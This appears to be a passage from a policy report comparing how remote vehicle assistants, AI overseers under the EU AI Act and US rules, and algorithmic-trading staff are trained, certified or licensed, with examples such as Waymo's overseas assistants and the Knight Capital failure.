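| Training | Company course, including time at the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazards | Company training, assessment and certification for each remote driving task | Company training, assessment and certification for each type of request |

Permits for test drivers and remote drivers are in effect licences, but the state checks only the applicant's driving record. The company designs the course, sends the DMV an outline of it and decides who has passed. No state examiner watches applicants at work, whereas NRC examiners do watch reactor operators.

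Only the employer certifies remote assistants. It may assign a request only to an assistant it has certified for that kind of request, and it must keep an up-to-date list of who can handle which kinds. Assistants can work abroad. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, the DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts as valid.

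The rules on fatigue also differ by role and vehicle type. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it will keep fatigue from causing errors, but the law limits hours only for remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles, who may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. The testing article has no fatigue rule for remote assistants.

California gives the two remote roles almost the same authority. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, even though companies describe the remote assistant's job as giving advice.

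Other rules govern how companies answer emergency calls. The California State Assembly paper reports that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, companies that test light vehicles without a driver have had to run an emergency line answered within 30 seconds by someone aware of the vehicle's situation.

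Shortening those calls would have required more staff or cars that handled dead traffic lights better. Better-qualified assistants would have made little difference. The new rules require each company to explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, but they set no minimum.

### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies 14 questions about remote staff. The same month, Waymo told a Senate hearing that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though the whole fleet is presumably never on the road at once.

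Waymo can manage with so few assistants because they answer requests from the cars instead of watching the cars. After each request, an assistant returns to a pool to wait for another. Waymo also told the senator that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, was also quick to respond. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the senator that the company's specialists can only offer suggestions, which the lorry follows if it finds a safe way to do so. The main points of the seven replies, with one exception that Motional explained later, were these:

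| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | Driving licence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | Multi-day course and simulations, certification, then supervised work with live vehicles |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, except for a few people with a disability that rules it out | About 60 days in class, on a closed course and on the job |
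| Nuro | No | United States | US | A qualification programme, with no details given |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Classroom, behind the wheel and simulated cases, with sign-off by a team lead |
| Waymo | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | A test for each type of request, repeated certification every six months |
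| Zoox | No | United States | US | Initial training, and more when the tools or service area change |

Waymo says nobody has used its 2 mph tool outside training.

On paper, Waymo's scheme is among the most demanding. Each assistant's account gives access only to the functions that person is certified for, and an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. Staff in the United States handle the hardest cases, such as collisions and dealing with the police. In 2025 the company had TÜV SÜD, a German testing firm, audit the programme against an industry code of practice. Assistants must recertify every six months, but Waymo chose that interval itself and could lengthen it at any time.

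Frequent renewal makes sense because the work changes quickly. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. A certificate earned in 2022 would mostly have covered a problem that the cars now handle without remote help.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws five findings from companies' replies. The most important for licensing is that no company would say how often its remote assistants step in. Several called the figure confidential. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether an assistant changes a car's plan several times an hour or once a week, so they can't judge how much skill the job needs or how quickly an idle assistant would lose that skill.

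The report finds that Waymo is the only company with assistants overseas and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lack a US driving licence. It argues that road rules differ between countries and that a US licence is the least the public should expect. Waymo responds that its Philippine staff hold a local licence, have clean driving records, pass an English test and learn the road rules of the places they serve. That seems a fair substitute for the theory part of a driving test. Neither country's licence is much evidence that a person can interpret an unfamiliar street from camera images, which is most of the job.

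The fourth finding concerns latency, the delay on the connection between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and each company had decided for itself what was acceptable. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it also says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant takes several seconds to answer a car that can stop by itself, but it matters more when someone is steering remotely, because a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only company that lets staff drive remotely, supplied no latency figures.

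The last finding is that an incident involving a school bus casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate further and is working on legislation, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

### Adviser or driver?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises preliminary findings by federal investigators, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote assistants the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car illegally drove past the bus. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus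 Passing* (2026) attributes the manoeuvre to a remote assistance error.

Markey's office asks whether that assistant had a US driving licence. Preparing for a US driving test would have taught them to stop for a school bus, but the car had already stopped. The assistant's task was to look at the picture and see that the bus's lights were on.

The incident also reveals a gap in the companies' safeguard, which relies on a car's ability to reject advice that its own sensors contradict. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But when a car requests help determining whether a bus's signals are active, its own sensor data is inconclusive, so it has little to check the answer against.

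Waymo says its assistants supply information, while the car does all the steering and braking and decides whether to use that information. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, accepts that the assistants don't operate the car by remote control, but he thinks they sometimes do part of the driving.

At the Senate hearing, Waymo called an assistant's guidance "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that a modern car's accelerator pedal is also one of many inputs to a computer, yet the person pressing it is still a driver. In his view, if an assistant tells the car the colour of a traffic light and the car acts on the answer, the assistant has completed part of the driving task.

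Koopman suggests that such a car drops briefly from Level 4 automation to Level 2. According to the NTSB's explanation of the engineering standard, a Level 4 vehicle handles all the driving within set conditions and no human has to take over. At Level 2, a human driver has to supervise throughout. In an earlier post, *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman more bluntly calls the industry's account of remote assistance a way to "dodge accountability" for removing safety drivers too soon.

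California's definitions give this argument some support. The dynamic driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, and a remote driver is someone who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. Under a literal reading, a person who tells a car that a bus's signals are off has performed part of that task. But giving information also fits the definition of a remote assistant, which the DMV would probably apply instead.

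The qualifications a remote worker needs depend on how the regulator classifies the work. In California, someone in an office who approves a route around a blocked lane is a remote assistant, and needs a driving licence from any country and their employer's certificate. If the DMV called the same act remote driving, they would need a state permit in their own name, three years with a licence and a clean record. In Germany, approving a manoeuvre is part of technical supervision, so that person would need either an engineering or technician's qualification or three years' experience and a yearly test.

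German officials wanted supervisors to be engineers, but they proposed different requirements for people who steer a vehicle remotely. The *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), a draft from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, which was also behind the AFGBV, counts a person who steers a vehicle remotely as its driver. It requires them to be in Germany and to have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for at least three years.

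Companies have an obvious interest in classifying their operators as remote assistants rather than remote drivers, and some tools make the classification difficult. Tesla's operators would need a remote driver's permit to take control of a car on a California road. Waymo's 2 mph tool makes a car move at a preset speed and steering angle, and an assistant and a regulator could plausibly disagree about whether using it is a suggestion or driving.

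This dispute may focus too much on the word "driver", because governments already license people who only advise. Air traffic controllers, for example, are licensed but don't fly the aircraft. American aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Waymo rejects the comparison with dispatchers because they monitor a flight from start to finish, while its assistants don't monitor whole trips. The jobs do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that the assistants need no licence.

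A better test might be how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anything would catch it. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, points out that remote assistants have many different roles, all of which affect safety. But checking from a camera whether a car's seats are clean hardly calls for a licence, while deciding whether a school bus is picking up children might. Waymo already makes similar distinctions when it certifies people for one type of request at a time, so a regulator could take over certification for the more dangerous types and leave the rest to the company.

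### The UK's user-in-charge and licensed operator

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility to companies, which largely removes the need to decide who is driving. Its rules for a vehicle depend on whether someone inside could drive it.

The "user-in-charge" is a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it, because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the driving instead.

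The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", which requires the user-in-charge to take over within a set time. The immunity ends when that time runs out, even if they have not responded. It also doesn't cover a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. Because the Act otherwise treats the user-in-charge as the driver, they need an ordinary driving licence and must be fit to drive.

The Act adds no special qualification for the user-in-charge, and there is little need for one. A feature counts as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in case they need to step in. The user-in-charge, unlike California's test driver, may therefore stop watching the road, but must still be able to notice a demand to take over.

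A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The licence-holder will normally be a company, and the Act creates no personal licence for the people in its control room. Bitkom wants Germany to copy this model. A company that could lose its licence, and so the use of its whole fleet, has a strong reason to train its staff well. But if it dismisses a careless assistant, nothing in the Act stops that person from taking the same job at another firm.

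Much of this is not yet in force. The operator licensing scheme depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

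## The case for assigning oversight roles without a personal licence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes organisations responsible for choosing competent people to oversee AI and giving them real power. It creates no examination or licence for these overseers. The UK takes a similar approach to control-room staff for driverless vehicles.

The main argument for this approach is that the work varies widely. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and border control. A recruiter who reviews rejected CVs and an engineer who monitors software that runs a water network would learn little of use from the same course. Licensing both would require separate examinations, and perhaps a type rating for each product. The NRC can test people on individual plants because the United States has fewer than 100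 power reactors in operation. Far more employers than that use software to sift CVs, and they use many different products.

An employer can also brief its overseers within days of a vendor retraining its model, faster than an examining body can respond. A licence does little to give people authority at work, because only the employer can cut a caseworker's caseload or stop a manager from reversing the caseworker's decisions.

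The best argument for licensing reactor operators was that emergencies are too rare for an employer to learn who would cope with one. This argument applies less to a benefits office, where each overseer decides hundreds of cases a year and claimants appeal some of the bad decisions. It applies more to hiring, because rejected applicants seldom find out why they failed, so an employer could have a poor overseer for years without noticing.

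### What the provider must build in

The Act divides oversight between the deployer and the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy that includes the 2026 amendments, covers the provider's part. The provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells fraud-detection software to benefits offices might build in a pause button and specify in the instructions that a caseworker must read the file before stopping anyone's payments.

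The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives information or recommendations to people who make the decision.
- Interpret the output correctly.
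- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. It covers self-control only through automation bias and omits fitting intentions.

The requirements in Article 14 apply to the product, so an overseer who falls short of them doesn't breach the article. This matters most for automation bias. A provider can show an inspector that a stop button works, but it can only encourage awareness of the bias, through warnings, training material or a better screen. Whether the overseer is still aware of it after 300 correct outputs in a row depends mostly on the deployer and the overseer.

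artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains Article 14. Where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits that they can't override themselves. They should also help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties of their own.

### What the deployer must do

The central rule, in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, is that the deployer must assign oversight to a natural person who has enough competence, training and authority for the job and receives "the necessary support". A company therefore can't assign oversight to a department in general or to another AI system. Training a junior employee well isn't enough either if that employee has no power to reject an output.

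"Support" may be the most useful word in the paragraph. It could plausibly cover enough time per case, access to the original documents and a technician available by phone, although the Act doesn't specify any of these.

Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could give the job to its radiologists or set up a separate safety team.

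Several other duties in Article 26 affect an overseer's daily work. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces these rules. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them.

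All of these duties fall on the organisation. A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Act has no penalty for the employee who approved a bad output, and no way to bar that person from the same job elsewhere.

### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. A football stadium might use it to find banned supporters in the crowd. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on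 a phone.

Recital 73 makes the rule easier to follow. The two people can work for the same organisation or different ones, and one can be the person using the system. Automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. At the stadium, the camera operator and a colleague could each look at the two photographs and press a button.

The rule depends on a second person catching errors that the first one misses, which is far from certain if both see the same match score on the same screen. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first person's answer.

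The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are presumably among the main users of the technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A national parliament could therefore remove the second check in the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

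Police still need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. These limits serve a different purpose from the two-person rule. A judge who authorises a search decides whether the police have good reason to look for someone, and may never see the face that the software later picks out.

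### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A bleed detector like iScreen would probably fall into this second group if a hospital used it in Europe. The reasons given for the delay are that technical standards and national regulators were running late.

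Articles 14 and 26 both move to the new dates, so no deployer yet has a duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer. Some deployers will go without that duty for much longer. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the unchanged model. (In this provision, "operators" means providers, deployers, importers and other businesses, not the person at the screen.) Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

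This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged. An employer that buys a CV-sifting product in November 2027 could use it for years without any duty under Article 26 to choose competent overseers, while a competitor that buys a new and possibly safer product a month later would have the full set of duties.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original version required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

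Article 4 never required certificates. In its pre-Omnibus guidance, *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers*, the European Commission told employers that they did not have to measure their employees' knowledge of AI. According to the National Law Review, employers should keep a record of what they had done but did not need external certification. The amendment therefore removed a standard that nobody had to test. It also doesn't lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires them to be competent.

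Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to some of the most dangerous machines, including aircraft, ships' equipment and road vehicles, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. Their own safety laws are supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements for system design, including Article 14. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery law. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. A factory robot will therefore need controls that let a person oversee it, but the duty to find a competent person and give them authority will have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law.

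### The American version

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. The nearest thing to a general standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It lists outcomes for organisations to aim at, grouped under four functions. Several of these outcomes concern roles. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication that are clear throughout the organisation. Govern 2.2 covers training for staff and partners. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and distinguish people's roles in overseeing AI and working alongside it.

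Map 3.4 is the item closest to certification. Under it, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for ensuring that operators are proficient, along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. The item is undemanding, because an organisation could meet it by recording that it had reviewed the available certificates and found none worthwhile. No inspector checks compliance with the framework, although a customer or a court might ask whether a company followed it.

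Federal agencies have firmer obligations under Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that operators of this AI receive sufficient and periodic training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, and the agency decides how often to provide it.

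As written, this goes further than Article 26, which mentions neither assessment nor repetition. The memorandum also requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and then had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements.

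The requirements also have exceptions. Small, temporary pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary.

The easiest way to avoid the training requirement may be to conclude that a use isn't high-impact. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on AI in hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM considers using AI to screen CVs and summarise candidates generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials approve the output without that review, the use is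 high-impact. Agencies must assess their own workflow and document their conclusion.

OPM reasons that a decision with an independent justification doesn't rest on the AI. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

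The worry seems justified, because the exemption undermines the training rule. An agency that trusts its officials to review records independently no longer has to train and assess them under M-25-21. Yet an assessment might show whether they do review the record or just skim it and agree with the summary. The agencies that most need to assess their officials could also be the most confident that they don't have to.

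The European Commission, by contrast, concluded in draft guidelines from May 2026 that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A CV-sifting tool is still high-risk if a recruiter reads its recommendations. Under the Act, a provider can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting why a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

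### A role definition for a benefits-fraud overseer

Suppose a city benefits office buys software that flags claims for suspected fraud. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so it should cover this software if the office relies on it to stop payments. The office could define the overseer's role as follows, though the numbers are invented and a real office would have to set its own.

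| Item | Wording | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The head of benefits appoints each overseer by name. Overseers report to the quality team, not to the manager with the savings target. | Partly. The office must assign the job to a person, but it chooses the reporting line. |
| Competence | Two years of benefits casework and a course on this software. Before starting, and every year after that, the overseer judges 40 old cases, 10 of which the software got wrong. | Partly. Competence and training are compulsory; the experience, the test and the interval aren't. |
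| Main task | Review every flagged claim before the office stops a payment or demands money back. Read the file and write down a first view before opening the software's score. | Partly. The office must provide oversight and follow the provider's instructions, which may or may not set this order. |
| Missed cases | Check 20 randomly chosen unflagged claims a month. | Only if the provider's instructions include it. |
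| Time | At least 30 minutes per claim and at most 12 claims a day. No target for confirmed frauds. | Not expressly, though "necessary support" may imply enough time. |
| Power over a case | Reject any flag without asking a manager. | Mostly. The overseer needs the necessary authority, and the software must allow an override. |
| Power over the system | Halt all new flags for up to 24 hours. The head of benefits then decides whether to restart. | Partly. The software needs a means of stopping it, and the office must suspend it if it may present a risk. The 24 hours are the office's choice. |
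| Escalation | Report three wrong flags with the same cause in one week to the quality lead that day. The quality lead informs the provider and the regulator if claimants may be at risk. | Partly. The office must inform both without undue delay. It chooses the trigger and the person. |
| Record | Log the score, the first view, the decision, the reason and the minutes spent, whether or not the overseer agrees with the software. Keep the log for two years. | Partly. The office must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months. |
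| Notice | Check that the decision letter tells the claimant that the office used AI and how to ask for a review. | Partly. The Act requires notice of the AI. Rights of appeal against a benefits decision come mainly from national law. |

The Act addresses nearly every item, but the only number it gives is six months for logs. Its most serious omission is time per case. Twelve claims at 30 minutes each take six hours. If the office raised the load to 100 claims, the overseer would have less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The overseer would still have the same training and formal power to reject a flag, but would hardly ever have grounds to use it. A regulator could argue that the office had failed to provide the necessary support, but would have no figure to cite.

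The office gains most from the items it adds voluntarily. Writing down a first view before seeing the score is meant to limit automation bias. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify only their overrides may accept bad outputs, so the office requires a reason for every decision, including agreement. Keeping overseers away from the manager with the savings target helps them maintain fitting intentions, which the Act does not address.

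Other laws fill some of the gaps. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects, so the office would probably need a genuine human review even without the AI Act. If a US federal agency used the same software and treated it as high-impact, M-25-21 would require some form of periodic assessment, though not the 40 cases or the yearly interval.

Part of the role definition would also reach the regulator. Public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, confirms that the duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that they will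 have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A benefits office could attach its role definition to the assessment. Most private employers that use AI for hiring don't have to do this assessment, so they need not show anyone outside the company what their overseers are supposed to do.

### Who decides what "competence" means?

The main objection to the European approach is that the law requires overseers to be competent without defining competence, and nobody checks whether they are. The Act defines "AI literacy" but not "competence". It sets no syllabus, minimum experience or pass mark, and there is no public register of overseers. A benefits office could show a caseworker a one-hour video, declare them competent and assign them to oversight the same day. The regulator might find out only after a complaint or a serious incident.

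The employer also has a conflict of interest of the kind that ISO's draft standard guards against, because it trains the overseer, decides whether the training worked and needs to fill the post quickly. American reactor companies have the same conflict, but the NRC checks how they test their operators. The AI Act has no comparable routine check on overseers.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a guideline on human oversight that is not legally binding but is more concrete than the EU AI Act. The agency recommends that the provider and deployer each have a governance model with a multidisciplinary team, written procedures and regular risk assessments. Everyone who works with the system should be trained in how it meets the Act's requirements, how to use its monitoring screens and how the governance model works. Because high-risk systems can do so much damage, these people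 should then be evaluated in some way to make sure they have absorbed the training.

One of the guideline's running examples is a system for granting aid to families. The officials who award the aid should receive plain-language information on how accurate the system's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Families should be able to learn why they received a particular amount or were refused. Officials can check the system's output against this information, which they couldn't do with a score alone.

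To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test its users' judgement. A benefits office could plant a few false fraud flags each month and count how many its overseers reject, provided that no planted flag stopped a real payment. This is the closest measure in the European material to the failed-automation drills that reactor operators practise. It would also produce figures that an inspector could ask to see.

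However, the guideline leaves the important decisions to the deployer. It recommends evaluation but sets no minimum standard, so an office whose overseers catch two in ten planted errors could still claim to have followed it.

European standards bodies are working on something more precise. AESIA highlights prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which was still under development in December 2025. Once the EU formally recognises the final version, a provider that follows it may be able to rely on it as evidence that its product complies with the Act. But this mechanism exists for the design requirements, including Article 14. A standard can specify what a stop button must do, and it may well improve the information that overseers receive. It is less likely to settle whether a particular caseworker is competent,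 because ensuring competence is the deployer's duty under Article 26.

The Commission could deal with that gap more directly. The Omnibus explicitly adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission could ask for very little in them, or it could ask every deployer to write down what its overseers must be able to do, how it tests them and how many pass. The second option would keep the main advantage of the European approach, since a hospital and a benefits office could set completely different tests. The regulator would then inspect the tests and results instead of examining each overseer, much as the NRC already does with the requalification programmes that reactor companies run. It would need enough inspectors, and the EU has just delayed its high-risk rules partly because national authorities weren't ready.

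## Named responsibility for algorithms in finance and the armed forces

Article 26 of the AI Act concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. In automated trading, oversight at that stage often comes too late, because an algorithm can send thousands of orders before a trader has read the first one. Whoever designed the algorithm or approved its release has more influence over the outcome than the trader monitoring it. American and British financial regulators therefore also set requirements for the individuals who design and approve algorithms. Armed forces also assign responsibility to individuals, mostly the commanders who authorise force and the crews who apply it.

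### The American examination for algorithm designers

FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) announced that more people would have to register as "Securities Traders" from 30 January 2017. The change covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or convertible debt, and anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. They must pass the Series 57 examination. The current rule, FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, keeps this requirement. Registration is in effect a licence to lead such work at a member firm, although a private body issues it.

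According to a 2016 SEC notice, FINRA hoped to prevent misconduct such as failing to check orders for accuracy, flooding markets with messages, and making "wash sales", in which the same party is on both sides of a trade. FINRA thought that designers who knew more about securities rules would cause fewer of these problems.

Under the rule, a head trader who designs a strategy and a lead developer who runs the team that programs it must both register, but a junior developer on the team presumably need not. FINRA wants each firm to have one or more registered people who understand both the trading idea and the software well enough to judge whether the result complies with the rules. Software that only suggests investments is exempt until someone connects it to a system that can place orders.

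FINRA generally counts a change as significant if it alters the code in a way that affects the strategy's logic. Switching to a new data supplier usually doesn't count, while changing the index that a strategy follows usually does. This definition fits machine learning poorly because retraining a model on last month's prices may change how a firm trades without anyone editing the code. The firm could then argue that no registered person needed to be involved.

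The examination is also fairly basic. FINRA's *Series 57* lists 50 questions, 41 on trading and nine on record-keeping, trade reporting and settlement, and describes the test as meant for entry-level staff. Candidates must also pass a general examination on the securities industry. A pass is evidence that a developer understands concepts such as wash sales, but not that they can write software that avoids them.

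The collapse of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, illustrates the gap. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's developers reused a software flag that had once activated a discontinued function, and a technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, the flag activated the old function, which sent millions of unwanted orders. Under the current rule, Knight's lead developer would have to register, but the technician probably would not, because FINRA excludes staff who only integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems. Neither would have learned much about releasing software safely by preparing for the Series 57 exam.

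### The British certificate for people who approve algorithms

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and, for banks and insurers, also the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. They approve the most senior managers, while firms check less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm. Under the FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, firms may let employees perform these jobs only if they hold a certificate. The employer issues the certificate, but it has much of the legal force of a licence.

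Algorithmic trading is one of the jobs on the list. The FCA requires certificates for people who approve the release of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of several. People who decide whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or who have significant responsibility for managing how that compliance is monitored, also need one. Using an existing algorithm on a new exchange counts as a release, so someone has to approve it again.

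The FCA also addresses cases where several people sign. If a lawyer approves one aspect and an engineer another, both need certificates. If a junior and a senior employee approve the same aspect, only the senior one counts as the approver. But if the firm's procedures let the senior person sign without a detailed review, both count as approvers. The AI Act has no comparable rule for a benefits office where a supervisor countersigns the caseworker's decisions.

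The two countries' requirements compare as follows:

| | United States: FINRA registration | United Kingdom: certification for algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Lead designers, developers and modifiers, and those who direct them | Those who approve releases, manage monitoring or decide on compliance |
| Who decides | FINRA, after the firm sponsors the candidate | The firm |
| What they check | Knowledge of trading and its rules | Honesty, competence and financial soundness, with references from past employers |
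| How often | One examination, then yearly training; registration normally lapses after two years away | Every year |
| Algorithms from a vendor | Staff who commission, significantly modify or monitor them must register | Same certificates as for in-house algorithms |
| After a failure | A 30-day wait to retake the examination, or 180 days after a third failure; FINRA can suspend or bar people for misconduct | No certificate, so the person may not do that job at the firm; the FCA can ban people from the industry |

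Each scheme misses some of the people the other covers. A British developer who writes an algorithm but can't approve it needs no certificate for algorithmic trading. The British rules might not have covered Knight's technician either, but they would have covered whoever approved the release.

### Has naming people worked in finance?

A British firm must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. According to the FCA's *The Certification Regime*, one of these managers must also be responsible for the firm's compliance with the certification rules. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can use the "duty of responsibility" to penalise the manager in charge of the area where the breach occurred, if that manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

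They have never brought a case under that duty, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal commentary on the government's planned reforms. But in 2023 the PRA used a separate conduct rule for senior managers to fine the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The case is encouraging for people who want named responsibility for AI, because the regulator could identify one person whose job had been to manage the risk. Such cases are rare, though, and the fine came five years after the migration.

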